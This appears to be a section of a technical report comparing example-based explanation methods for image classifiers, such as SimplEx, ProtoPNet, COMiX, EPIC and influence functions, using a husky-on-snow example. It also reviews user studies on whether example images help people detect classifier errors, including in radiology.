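Several other methods explain a classification by showing images, but the images mean different things. A neighbour is a stored image that the network represents similarly to the one being classified. A prototype stands for a class or for part of an object. An influential image is a training image whose removal would change the prediction.

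A classifier might label a photograph of a husky on snow "wolf" for several reasons. It may treat snow as evidence for "wolf" because most wolves in its training set stood on snow. Someone may have mislabelled a batch of training huskies as wolves, or the training set may contain no huskies on snow.

An archetype explanation might give the photograph a weight of 0.5 on an archetype whose exemplars are a wolf, a skier and a snowmobile, all on snow. If that archetype's own margin favours "wolf", the user has good reason to suspect that the classifier is relying on the snow. The user would probably not notice mislabelled huskies, because the extraction doesn't use labels and the user sees only a few exemplars.

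### SimplEx

SimplEx describes a new image as a mixture of images from a set that the user chooses, called the corpus. The corpus need not come from the training set. A doctor, for instance, could choose images of patients they have treated. SimplEx finds the closest mixture as in the calculation of simplex coordinates, but with corpus images in place of archetypes, and it does not use the corpus labels. The mixture also leaves a residual, and the earlier bound on the error in the class scores still applies.

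A mixture of 1,000 images could have hundreds of small weights. To shorten the mixture, Crabbé and colleagues use the penalty described earlier, which sums all the weights except a chosen number of the largest. If the weights are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.06 and 0.04 and the two largest are exempt, the penalty is 0.2. Moving all the weight to the first two images reduces the penalty to zero but may lengthen the residual.

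SimplEx also shows which pixels make a corpus image relevant. It compares each corpus image with a baseline that should contain no information, such as an all-black picture for MNIST. The calculation for pixel i of corpus image c has two steps:

1. Change the baseline into the corpus image along a straight line, and add up the changes in the latent representation that come from pixel i. The result is a vector called the integrated Jacobian: j = (pixel's value in the corpus image − its value in the baseline) × (average slope of the latent representation in that pixel along the line).
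2. Measure how far this vector points towards the new image: p = j · (h − h₀) / ‖h − h₀‖², where h and h₀ are the latent representations of the new image and the baseline. This number is the projected Jacobian.

A positive value means that the pixel moves the corpus image's representation in the direction of the new image, and a negative value means that the pixel moves it in the opposite direction. If the mixture has no residual, all the values sum to one after they are multiplied by the corpus weights.

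Suppose the husky photograph lies at (4, 0) relative to the baseline and its mixture gives equal weight to a wolf on snow and a husky on a lawn. The table adds up the pixels in each region.

| Corpus image | Region | Integrated Jacobian | Projected Jacobian | Multiplied by weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf on snow | Wolf | (1, 2) | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Wolf on snow | Snow | (3, 0) | 0.75 | 0.375 |
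| Husky on lawn | Husky | (5, −2) | 1.25 | 0.625 |
| Husky on lawn | Lawn | (−1, 0) | −0.25 | −0.125 |

In the wolf photograph, the snow contributes three times as much to the match as the wolf does, but it may still matter less to the label. For example, if a shift of (x, y) raises the margin of "wolf" over "husky" by x + 3y, the snow adds 3 to the margin and the wolf adds 7. Crabbé and colleagues prove that passing the integrated Jacobians through the final layer in this way gives Integrated Gradients, so the user can compute contributions to both the match and the label, and should look at both.

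The choice of baseline also matters, because a pixel with the same value in the baseline and the corpus image always scores zero. With a black baseline, for example, a wolf's black fur could never appear important.

### The SimplEx experiments of 2021

Crabbé and colleagues tested SimplEx on two small networks, one that recognizes MNIST digits and one that predicts deaths from prostate cancer. For each network, they used a corpus of training examples (1,000 digits or 100 patients) to reconstruct the latent representations of test examples, and they ran each experiment ten times. They measured the fit by R², which is negative if a reconstruction is worse than using the average test example.

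SimplEx reached an R² close to 1 for both the latent representations and the class scores, and its accuracy levelled off at about five corpus examples. Averages of the nearest corpus neighbours, weighted either equally or by closeness, were less accurate. They got worse beyond a small number of neighbours because every additional neighbour received some weight, even if it was irrelevant.

The representer method writes a class score as a sum over the training images. Its R² for the scores was −7.2 ± 6.6 on MNIST and about −66 million ± 61 million on the cancer data. These figures are a poor guide to the method's value, because its theorem requires the whole training set and a network at a stationary point of its loss. The experiment used only the corpus, and ordinary training rarely reaches a stationary point. Crabbé and colleagues suggest both as explanations for the low R² values.

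A test compared the projected Jacobians with Integrated Gradients by blacking out the pixels each method ranked most important in a corpus of 500 digits and measuring how much longer the residuals of 100 test images became. When few pixels were blacked out, those chosen by the projected Jacobians lengthened the residuals more, but the two methods were equivalent when many were blacked out. The test somewhat favours the projected Jacobians because it measured effects on the latent representation, whereas Integrated Gradients measures effects on a class score.

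In another test, the researchers mixed 100 handwritten letters with 100 digits and tried to pick out the letters by their long residuals. The neighbour averages did this about as well as SimplEx. None of the experiments used photographs or a large modern classifier, so they do not show how well a corpus would reconstruct the representations of such a classifier.

### Replacing the corpus with archetypes

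Wedenborg and colleagues contrast their learned archetypes with methods that use a fixed, user-defined corpus. Archetypes give the reader fewer images to study. If each SimplEx explanation uses five corpus images, 100 explanations could involve 500 different images, whereas ten archetypes with two exemplars each involve only 20.

Extracting archetypes also makes users less likely to hide a fault by accident through their choice of examples. With a corpus of dogs photographed indoors, a user could not see that the husky's representation resembles that of a snowy scene. The residual would probably be long, but the user would not learn why. Crabbé and colleagues leave the problem of choosing the best corpus for future work.

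Archetypes also make the weights more reliable. Both networks in the 2021 experiments had 50-dimensional latent representations, so only a corpus of at most 51 examples could guarantee unique weights. The corpora had 100 and 1,000 examples, so different sets of weights could fit an image equally well, although the sparsity penalty rules out some of these ties.

A large SimplEx corpus usually leaves a smaller residual than ten archetypes do. Each SimplEx weight also refers to an actual image, so readers don't have to judge how well an exemplar matches its archetype.

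The user may also have information about the corpus that the network lacks. Crabbé and colleagues describe a British patient whose outcome the cancer model predicted wrongly. In a corpus of American patients, the closest mixture contained only similar patients whose outcomes the model had predicted correctly, so the prediction looked sound. In a British corpus, the model had wrongly predicted the outcome of the patient with the most weight. Only a British doctor would have had reason to doubt the prediction. Archetypes from a single training collection cannot be adapted to each doctor's experience in this way.

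Pixel-level explanations are still possible with archetypes, because each archetype is itself a mixture of real images. If an image has a weight sₖ on archetype k, and training image n makes up a share cₖₙ of that archetype, the weight of the training image in the full mixture is

wₙ = Σₖ sₖ cₖₙ

If an archetype is 70% one photograph and 30% another, a weight of 0.6 on the archetype becomes weights of 0.42 and 0.18 on the two photographs. The analyst can then compute projected Jacobians for them, as in SimplEx. However, these photographs are often unusual and at the edge of the data, and the user may never have seen them.

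### Nearest neighbours in latent space

The nearest neighbours are the stored images whose latent representations lie closest to that of the new image. Finding them requires no training, only storing one vector per image and searching those vectors. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, which Nicolas Papernot and Patrick McDaniel proposed in 2018, uses neighbours in latent space to put a prediction in context.

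Neighbours are typically easier to interpret than archetypes because they resemble the new image as a whole, at least in the network's representation. But they do not show how the new image differs from them. Suppose the new image lies at (3, 3) and the stored images lie at (2, 2), (2, 3), (3, 2) and (8, 8). The average of the three nearest is about (2.3, 2.3), which is 0.94 away from the new image. A mixture of five-sixths of the image at (2, 2) and one-sixth of the image at (8, 8) matches it exactly. A list of the three nearest neighbours would omit the image at (8, 8), which shows the direction in which the new image differs from them.

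Classifying an image by its neighbours' labels is often about as accurate as using the network's own final layer. In experiments reported in *COMiX* (Sivaprasad, Kangin and colleagues, 2025), a vote among three neighbours was 75.2% accurate on ImageNet, compared with 77.8% for the network that supplied the representations. On photographs of cars, the vote was slightly more accurate than the network, at 88.0% against 86.5%. An ordinary classifier does not use the neighbours to make its prediction, though, so a user should check whether the neighbours' majority label matches the predicted class.

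For the husky, the neighbours might be five wolves on snow. That would be consistent with a network that relies on snow, but also with one that relies on pointed ears and grey fur. The neighbours are more useful for finding labelling errors. If three of the five "wolves" are plainly huskies, their wrong labels are a likely cause of the misclassification. If even the nearest image is far away, the training set may lack huskies on snow.

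### Networks that classify by prototype

ProtoPNet, which *This Looks Like That* (2018) introduced, was designed to show which learned example patches the parts of an image resemble. A convolutional network turns the image into a grid of vectors, and each class has a fixed number of prototypes, typically ten. Hoffmann and colleagues give the similarity between a grid vector and a prototype at distance d as

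similarity = log((d + 1) / (d + ε))

where ε is a small positive number. With ε = 0.0001, the similarity is 9.2 at distance 0, 0.69 at distance 1 and 0.18 at distance 5, so only very close matches score highly. The network keeps each prototype's highest similarity anywhere in the image and computes the class scores as weighted sums of these values.

Near the end of training, ProtoPNet replaces each prototype with the closest patch vector from a training image of the same class. Every prototype therefore corresponds to part of a real image, which is generally not true of archetypes. *This Looks Like That* argues that explanations from prototypes found after training are not always faithful, because the model doesn't use those prototypes in its computation. The same objection applies to archetypes found after training.

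ProtoPNet requires training a new network, which is often less accurate than an ordinary one. Estimates of the drop in accuracy vary widely, even for the same type of network (ResNet-34) and the same dataset of 200 bird species (CUB-200). Sivaprasad and colleagues report 76.0% for the ordinary network and 72.4% for ProtoPNet, while *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs* (Boubekki and Clemmensen, 2026) reports 79.1% and 66.4%. Much evidently depends on how each group trained the networks.

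For the husky, ProtoPNet might draw a box around the snow and show a matching patch of snow from a wolf photograph, which would expose the false cue directly. The cue would be less clear if the box also contained a paw.

COMiX, the 2025 method by Sivaprasad and colleagues, instead matches individual features of the new image to those of training images. It uses a B-cos network, whose layers respond most strongly when the input points in the same direction as the learned weights. For any one image, the network's whole computation reduces to multiplication by a single matrix, so an analyst can trace each feature back to the pixels. COMiX then classifies the image as follows:

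1. Find the nearest training image and use its label as a provisional label.
2. Select the features that carry the most information about membership in that class.
3. For each selected feature, find the training images with the closest values.
4. Predict the most common label among these images, and highlight the matching regions.

In COMiX, much as in SimplEx, the user can replace the training images with a trusted collection, although the B-cos network still needs training. On ImageNet, COMiX was 74.3% accurate, compared with 77.8% for the B-cos network alone and 78.9% for a standard vision transformer.

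The evidence for COMiX's faithfulness is mixed. Sivaprasad and colleagues report that it scored 0.74 on an insertion test, compared with 0.49 for the best of six pixel-scoring methods. The test adds pixels in order of importance and measures how the prediction recovers, so higher is better. On the matching deletion test, where lower is better, COMiX had the worst score of the seven methods. The scores for the other six came from an earlier paper, so differences in the networks may account for part of the gap.

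They also prove that images with the same explanation get the same predictions, but the proof assumes that every vote agrees with the provisional label. This assumption fails in one of their examples, where a Bombay cat matches seven Bombay cats and one boxer dog.

If the training image nearest to the husky is a wolf on snow, the provisional label is "wolf", so COMiX selects the features that best identify wolves and may never compare those that identify huskies. The highlighted regions could still show that it matched the snow in the two images.

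### Prototypes for a finished network

Two newer methods find prototypes without retraining the layers that compute the latent representation. One of them, EPIC, illustrates each channel of the last grid of vectors (the same entry in every vector) with the five training images that activate that channel most. In an ordinary network, these images often have little in common because a channel responds to several unrelated features.

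Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2025), in *EPIC*, address this by learning an invertible matrix U that mixes the old channels into new ones. If z is the average of the grid vectors and A is the matrix of the final layer, the class scores do not change:

(A U⁻¹)(U z) = A z

Training adjusts only U. It finds the location where a channel is most active in one of its example images, and pushes that channel towards being the only active one there. This takes 20 passes over the example images, and up to 16 hours on one graphics card for the larger ImageNet networks. A ResNet-50 kept its accuracy of 80.8%. Borycki and colleagues published the method in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026.

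More than one explanation can leave the predictions unchanged. Suppose two channels have values of 2 and 1, and their weights for "wolf" are 1 and 3. They contribute 2 and 3 to a score of 5. If U replaces the channels with their sum and difference, the new values are 3 and 1, the new weights are 2 and −1, and the contributions are 6 and −1. The score is still 5. EPIC chooses among such descriptions by how cleanly the channels separate. This should make the descriptions easier to read, but it does not show that the network computes in those terms.

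The display is also incomplete, because EPIC ignores negative channel values and shows only the channels that contribute most. For the husky, the top channel might have five snowfields as its examples and highlight the snow in the photograph. The user would see that snow raises the score for "wolf", but not how much the channels left out of the display lower it. EPIC also works only for networks that average the grid and then apply a single linear layer.

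The k-means approach represents each class by several cluster centres. Boubekki and Clemmensen describe a general framework for it, based partly on a method from 2024. The analyst keeps the trained network fixed, clusters the latent representations of each class separately, and assigns a new image to the class of the nearest centre. The training images closest to a centre serve as examples of it.

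They also tested whether a class's weight vector in the final layer could serve as its prototype. The average cosine similarity between these vectors and the images of their class was about 0.5, compared with 0.79 to 0.93 for cluster centres. A weight vector shows which side of a boundary a class lies on, and the class's images may be far from the vector.

Another version assigns each patch to its nearest centre and predicts the class with the most patches. Including earlier layers gives a more detailed map of the image but lowers accuracy. The table shows Boubekki and Clemmensen's results for ResNet-34. STL10 is a set of photographs in ten classes.

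| Classifier | MNIST | STL10 | CUB-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.4% | 86.1% | 79.1% |
| Centres for whole images | 99.4% | 85.6% | 78.6% |
| Centres for patches, last block of layers | 99.4% | 85.5% | 75.2% |
| Centres for patches, last three blocks | 98.5% | 77.9% | 52.8% |
| ProtoPNet | 99.4% | 72.7% | 66.4% |

These centres are averages, and each belongs to one class. They can show that a class has several typical forms, but only an archetype can show that wolves, skiers and snowmobiles share a direction in latent space. The centres also faithfully explain only the new classifier's predictions. If a hospital keeps using the original final layer, the nearest centre may suggest a different class from the one that layer predicts.

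The husky might fall into a cluster of wolves on snow, separate from the cluster of wolves in forests. In the patch version, if 30 of the 49 patches contain snow and match a "wolf" centre, they outvote the 19 that match a "husky" centre. The map would make this error easy to see.

### When the network's similarity differs from ours

All these methods rely on distances or activations inside the network, so images they treat as similar may not look similar to people. Hoffmann and colleagues tested this on ProtoPNets trained to recognize birds. They started with a prototype of a bird's head that correctly matched the head in a test image, then changed the relevant pixels by at most 8/255 of the brightness range, which is too little for people to see. The prototype now matched the bird's stomach, with an even higher similarity, and the network still predicted the right species.

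This requires deliberate tampering, but Hoffmann and colleagues' other experiment does not. They compressed the training images of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files and left the others unchanged, as might happen when photographs come from different sources. The trained networks matched compressed test images of those species to sensible prototypes. With the uncompressed versions, which look almost the same to a person, the similarities dropped sharply. The networks had learned to use the compression marks, but the displayed patches did not show this.

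Ordinary changes to an image can also lead to poor prototype matches. *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022) rotated a test image by 25 degrees, and one of ProtoPNet's closest prototypes became a patch of background from another class. The same study found prototypes for "snowmobile" that looked more like aeroplanes, apart from one that contained snow.

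More recent designs have not clearly solved the problem. In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023), people compared 1,156 pairs of matches, and all but one of the later methods did worse than ProtoPNet. Greater accuracy does not seem to help either. *The challenge of representation learning* (2023) compared networks from AlexNet onwards and found that the more accurate ones were no better at predicting which images people consider similar.

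In defense of prototypes, the patches nearest to a prototype in *This Looks Like That* generally showed the same thing, such as the heads of black-footed albatrosses. Hoffmann and colleagues accept that prototypes are often useful, and found that training on altered images makes the matches more robust but somewhat reduces the model's accuracy.

Another reply concerns the boxes that ProtoPNet draws to show where a match occurred. ProtoPNet enlarges a coarse similarity map to the size of the image and draws a box around the top tenth of its values, as described in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023). The pixels that produced the match may lie outside this box. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) limits how much of the image each grid vector can depend on, which makes the location more trustworthy. It concedes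 that the gap between human and network similarity remains, and Elhadri and colleagues also consider this gap unresolved.

A user can learn something true and useful about a network from a mismatch, such as a husky placed beside a snowmobile. Matches that look sensible but were made for the wrong reason, as with the JPEG files, are more dangerous because they give the user no cause to investigate. Archetypes share this weakness, and even varied exemplars would not reveal invisible cues such as compression marks.

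### Training images that changed the prediction

Influence methods estimate how a prediction would change if a particular image had been missing from the training set. This depends on how the network was trained, so its latent representations alone are not enough to determine it. The direct approach is to retrain the network without the image, but doing this for each of a million images would mean training a million networks.

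Influence functions, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied to neural networks in 2017, approximate the result from a single trained network. For a training set of N images, removing image n changes the margin by approximately

(1/N) ∇m · H⁻¹ ∇Lₙ

Here Lₙ is the loss on image n, and the gradients ∇m and ∇Lₙ measure how the margin and the loss respond to small changes in the network's weights. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. For a network with ten million weights, H has 10¹⁴ entries, so practical versions need further approximations. The formula also assumes that training ended at a minimum of the loss.

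Suppose that 20 training images labelled "wolf" actually show huskies on snow. Influence scores might rank them among the images that most favour "wolf" over "husky" for the new photograph, and the user could correct their labels. But removing any one of them may barely change the prediction while the other 19 remain. Data Shapley, a related method, accounts for this redundancy by averaging an image's effect over many subsets of the training data, which requires much more computation.

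The representer method mentioned above is cheaper because it considers only the final layer. If training penalizes the squared weights of this layer with strength λ and reaches a stationary point, each class score satisfies

score = (1 / (2λN)) Σₙ (yₙ − pₙ)(hₙ · h)

where yₙ is 1 if training image n has that class label and 0 otherwise, pₙ is the probability that the network gives the class, and hₙ is the image's latent representation. An image contributes a lot if the network fits its label badly and its representation has a large dot product with that of the new image. A wolf with pₙ = 0.99 has a factor of 0.01, while a husky mislabelled "wolf" with pₙ = 0.4 has a factor of 0.6, so it counts 60 times as much for the same dot product.

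The penalty can reduce accuracy. Crabbé and colleagues' MNIST network was 94% to 96% accurate with the penalty they used for this comparison and more than 99% accurate without it.

One experiment used influence scores as mixture weights. It kept the corpus images with the highest positive scores, rescaled those scores to sum to one, and compared the resulting mixtures with those of SimplEx. The influence-based mixtures reconstructed the latent representations poorly. This shows that influence scores cannot replace simplex coordinates, but it doesn't count against using them to find harmful training images.

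### Choosing a method

The choice of method often depends partly on what the user can access or change. Archetypes, SimplEx and nearest neighbours need only the network's latent representations and a suitable set of images. Influence methods need the original training set, and ProtoPNet and COMiX can be used only if the user is allowed to replace the classifier.

The rest of the choice should depend on the error the user suspects. For the husky, archetypes or patch prototypes are a sensible first choice if the user suspects that the snow caused the error. Influence scores or labelled neighbours are better suited to checking for wrong training labels, and distances to neighbours help check whether the training set lacks huskies on snow. Editing the snow out of the photograph, as with the stork's marsh, can then test whether the snow affected the classification.

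| Method | Question answered | Retraining | Faithfulness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post hoc archetypes | Which extreme types combine to describe this image? | None | Approximate; the residual may decide the class | Exemplars only resemble the archetypes |
| SimplEx | Which images that I know combine to describe it? | None | Approximate; often a short residual with a large corpus | Depends on the chosen corpus; weights may not be unique |
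| Nearest neighbours | Which stored images does the network represent most similarly? | None | Exact distances, but the classifier does not use them | Does not show which shared feature matters |
| ProtoPNet | Which learned patches do its parts resemble? | Whole network | Similarities determine the scores | Matches and boxes can mislead; possible loss of accuracy |
| COMiX | Which training images share its class-defining features? | B-cos network | Matches determine the vote; mixed test results | A wrong provisional label selects the wrong features |
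| EPIC | Which channels raise the class score, and what activates them? | Only the added matrix | Same predictions, but a partial display | Many other sets of channels give the same scores |
| k-means prototypes | Which typical form of a class is closest? | None; clustering replaces the final layer | Exact for the new classifier only | Averages hide extremes; clustering scales poorly |
| Influence functions | Which training images changed the prediction? | None with the approximation | Approximate; assumes training reached a minimum | Expensive; redundant images hide one another's effect |
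| Representer method | How do training images add up to the class score? | Often, to meet its conditions | Exact only at a stationary point with the whole training set | Fails badly when its conditions do not hold |

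## Testing whether example images help people

An explanation can describe a classifier accurately without helping the person who reads it. Researchers therefore test explanations on people, and the results depend heavily on the task.

### Three outcomes

A study can measure whether participants can predict what the model will do with a new image, whether they notice when a prediction is wrong, or whether they make better decisions with the model than without it. Success at one does not guarantee success at the others. A person who accepts every prediction of a classifier that is right 90% of the time will also be right 90% of the time, but will notice none of its errors. Someone who has learned that the classifier labels every dog on snow "wolf" may predict its output well but still be unable to tell a husky from a wolf.

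Whether people like an explanation is a separate measure from these outcomes. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) asked participants to rate how well they understood an explanation method. The average rating was 3.8 out of 5 after the test, but it fell to 3.5 once participants had seen their scores. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians about textual and visual explanations. They gave the best ratings to a written report combined with a box drawn on the image, but half of them trusted false diagnoses.

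### Predicting what the model will do

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether example images show people what a single channel in the middle of a network responds to. Participants saw images that strongly activate the channel, and often others that hardly activate it, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. One condition used real photographs as examples, and another used synthetic images optimized to activate the channel.

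In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 92% of the time with real photographs and 82% with synthetic images. Without examples, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. A second experiment with 23 participants found no significant difference between experts and lay people. Nine examples tended to work better than one, and adding images that barely activate the channel also tended to help. With a single strongly activating example, accuracy was 73% for photographs and 65% for synthetic images.

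These figures are close to an upper limit, because the two new photographs came from opposite ends of the channel's range and Borowski and colleagues designed the task to let participants do as well as possible. Telling a strong activation from a moderate one would be harder. The figures also cover only predictions of one channel's activation, not of the class.

Newer studies test methods closer to the ones this report covers. Borycki and colleagues showed people an image with two EPIC explanations, one for each of the two highest-scoring classes, and found that participants could tell them apart better than chance. *ProDG* (2026), which generates its prototypes instead of retrieving them, compared an explanation built from the most strongly activated classes with one built from random classes. Participants did significantly better than chance on ImageNet. This comparison is easier because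 a random class usually has little to do with the image, so the result shows less about how well people understand the model.

*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested more directly whether people could predict failures. Two groups of 25 people judged what a program driving a simulated racing car would do in familiar and unfamiliar situations. Prototypes helped them anticipate when the program would fail, although their reported confidence did not rise. The benefit may be smaller for a classifier with hundreds of classes, because a driving program has only a few actions, all of which a lay person understands.

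### Noticing wrong predictions

The largest studies of error detection date from 2021 to 2023 and used classifiers that are now old. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay people to accept or reject labels from the network ResNet-34. Everyone saw the image, the label and the network's confidence. Some also saw a heatmap marking the pixels that an explanation method identifies as important, while others also saw the three nearest training images from the predicted class. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

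| Additional help | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap of the most prominent object, made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people did significantly better with neighbours than with Grad-CAM or the classifier-independent heatmap, but on dog breeds they did significantly worse with neighbours than with no additional help. The difficulty of the task explains much of this difference. When the network labelled a bee-eater "lorikeet", a lay person could see the mistake because the neighbours were lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked. Neighbours made a wrong label more convincing when the network confused two similar dog breeds, because they looked like the dog in the picture.

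Two thirds of the test images were misclassified, so a participant who rejected every label would have scored about 67%. Half of these were ordinary errors, and half were adversarial images, which the researchers had altered slightly to mislead the network. On dog breeds, every group scored below 67%, which means that participants accepted too many wrong labels.

Kim and colleagues tested prototypes in HIVE, a series of 19 studies with 50 participants each. In one task, participants saw a prediction about a bird with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With ProtoPNet, they believed 73.2% of the correct predictions and 53.6% of the wrong ones, so they caught 46.4% of the errors, no better than guessing. They believed 62.8% of the wrong predictions with ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree, and 67.2% with Grad-CAM heatmaps.

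In another task, participants saw explanations for four classes and picked the class they thought was right. For images that the model had classified correctly, they were right 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet, 33.8% with ProtoTree and 71.2% with Grad-CAM, compared with 25% for guessing. Prototypes did better than heatmaps in the first task but worse in the second.

The HIVE results do not show how much of the misplaced trust came from the explanations. Kim and colleagues hid the class names so that participants could not rely on their knowledge of birds. A group without explanations would then have had nothing to judge, so the researchers compared the results only with chance. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* adds that HIVE hid the strength of each match and sorted the prototypes by class, whereas many prototype networks do not work that way. People who saw the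 match strengths might have done better.

Borycki and colleagues found the same pattern in 2025. People who saw EPIC explanations were confident about correct predictions but had trouble identifying wrong ones.

### Examples from rival classes

Neighbours from the predicted class show only how well the image fits that class. *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) therefore compared showing five neighbours from the predicted class with showing one neighbour from each of the five most probable classes. Sixty lay people judged whether labels for bird photographs were correct. The photographs came from equally large sets of correct and wrong predictions.

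| | Five examples of the predicted class | One example from each of five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions rejected | 22.3% | 49.3% |
| Right predictions accepted | 91.0% | 79.8% |
| All answers correct | 54.6% | 64.6% |

The second group rejected many more errors, but also more correct predictions. Part of the improvement could therefore come from general suspicion. A standard measure from psychology, d′, separates the ability to tell right from wrong predictions from the overall tendency to reject:

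d′ = z(share of wrong predictions rejected) − z(share of right predictions rejected)

Here z(p) is the value below which a share p of a standard normal distribution lies. A person who rejects right and wrong predictions equally often has a d′ of zero. For the group averages in the table, d′ rises from 0.58 to 0.82, so the rival examples helped people tell right predictions from wrong ones, but they also made people more suspicious.

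This suspicion can make people less accurate when the classifier is usually right. The classifier in the study was right on 88.6% of the full test set, so a person who accepted every label would be too. If people behaved the same way on that set as they did in the study, 83.2% of their judgements would be correct with examples of the predicted class and 76.3% with examples of five classes. If accepting a wrong label is as bad as rejecting a correct one, examples of five classes are the better choice only when the classifier is wrong more than about 29% of the time. They could still be worth using at a lower error rate if accepting a wrong label is much worse, as it may be for a tumour.

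*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) summarizes earlier studies that found the same trade-off. Explanations that contrast several answers made people rely less on wrong advice, but also less on right advice. Naming a rival answer may not be enough to keep people from following wrong advice, though. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw the model's two most likely answers without example images. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right, but by only 5.3 points when it was wrong, a gain that was not statistically significant. They adopted the model's wrong suggestion 61% of the time.

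In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) improved people's detection of model errors using only examples from the predicted class. They asked 98 English speakers to judge a network's readings of handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script. One group saw each digit's three nearest neighbours, while the other saw three images that best matched the typical features of the predicted class, even if they looked less like the digit.

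Participants rated how correct each prediction was on a five-point scale. For wrong predictions, the average rating was 2.83 with nearest neighbours and 2.49 with typical examples. For right predictions, the averages were almost the same, at 4.35 and 4.33. Typical examples therefore made people slightly more doubtful of wrong predictions but not of right ones. A badly written digit often has equally odd neighbours in the wrong class, so the error is easier to see when the digit is compared with typical members of that class. The study had no group without examples, so it does not show whether either kind was better than the prediction alone.

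### Better decisions, including medical ones

In their 2021 study, Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how well people and the classifier would perform together on ordinary images. They left out the adversarial images and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in practice. They compared the results with those of the classifier working alone, accepting a label whenever its confidence exceeded a fixed threshold. On dog breeds, the classifier alone was correct in 81.1% of decisions, and people shown neighbours were correct in 82.9%. People who saw only the confidence or a heatmap did worse than the classifier alone.

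Neighbours were thus the best help on ordinary dog photographs but among the worst on the full test set, because the two sets contain different mixtures of images. The classifier labels about 71% of ordinary dog photographs correctly and with high confidence, so help that persuades people to accept its labels improves their decisions on those photographs. The same help leads to worse decisions on the full test set, where most labels are wrong.

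Rumberger, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Content-based image retrieval assists radiologists in diagnosing eye and orbital mass lesions*, gave 36 radiologists a tool that finds similar scans with confirmed diagnoses. Each radiologist diagnosed eight patients, four with the tool and four without. Accuracy was 73.6% with the tool and 63.2% without it (p = 0.049), and the time per patient hardly changed. On three of the 48 scans, however, accuracy fell from two-thirds to zero with the tool. The radiologists had no classifier's prediction to check, so the study tested similar images as a reference, not as an explanation.

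A smaller study of lung scans, *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT*, found a larger gain among trainees, from 35.7% to 53.6%, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.302). Earlier studies of similar software reported greater gains for students and residents. In one of them, readers had no other reference material when working without the tool, which would make the tool look more useful than it is in a hospital.

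The results are less favourable when examples accompany a prediction. In *Proto-Caps*, six radiologists assessed lung nodules with the model's prediction alone, with added scores for the nodule's features, or with both those scores and prototype images. The explanations raised diagnostic accuracy when the prediction was right and tended to cause more wrong diagnoses when it was wrong. Six participants are too few for a precise estimate, but the radiologists behaved like the lay people who judged dog breeds.

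Experience does not have a consistent effect. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians gained most from explanations. But among Rumberger and colleagues' participants, senior radiologists seemed to gain a lot. They were right in 77.4% of cases using only the retrieval tool and in 40.7% using only ordinary reference works. They chose which references to use, so this was not a fair comparison. Seniority is also different from experience with the task, as 28 of the 36 participants had little or no experience with scans of the eye socket.

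The kind of explanation matters too. The same 2025 paper cites Prinster and colleagues (2024), who found that radiologists improved more with explanations that marked features of the current X-ray than with prototypes that described the model in general. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 clinical studies that compared performance with and without explanations of any kind. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two.

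### What carries over to archetypes

None of these studies showed people a mixture of archetypes, so their results apply only by analogy. The experiment by Borowski and colleagues is the closest match, because the images it showed, like an archetype's exemplars, illustrate one direction in a layer. It supports using real photographs instead of decoded pictures, showing more than one exemplar, and adding images with a small weight on the archetype. But its participants distinguished extreme cases, whereas the reader of an archetype explanation has to judge an image with an intermediate weight, such as 0.4.

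Psychology offers arguments for both typical and extreme examples. *Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026), a position paper about data in tables, argues for typical ones. People often judge how likely something is by comparing it with a mental image of a typical case. Showing the model's own typical case replaces this possibly biased mental image. The same habit could also explain over-trust, since people may accept a wrong label just because the image resembles the examples.

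Wedenborg and colleagues take their psychological evidence for extremes from a 2010 paper by Tyler Davis and Bradley Love, who found that people remember a category as more different from the categories they contrast it with than it really is. Someone who learns to tell herons from storks, for example, might remember herons as greyer than most herons are. Extreme exemplars could match these exaggerated memories and make the differences between classes easier to see.

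The match is imperfect because the ideal people remember depends on the competing category. Post hoc archetypal analysis does not use class labels, so an archetype is extreme relative to all the images. It may be extreme in brightness or viewing angle, which does not help distinguish a heron from a stork.

Extremes are also less suited to helping people detect errors. In the studies of neighbours, people could reject a label because the examples looked unlike the image. But an image that mixes three archetypes with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 may look unlike all its examples even when the classifier is right. Readers who treat this as a warning will reject correct predictions. Ford and Keane's examples were also further from the image than its nearest neighbours, but they were typical of the predicted class, so their success is weak evidence about extremes.

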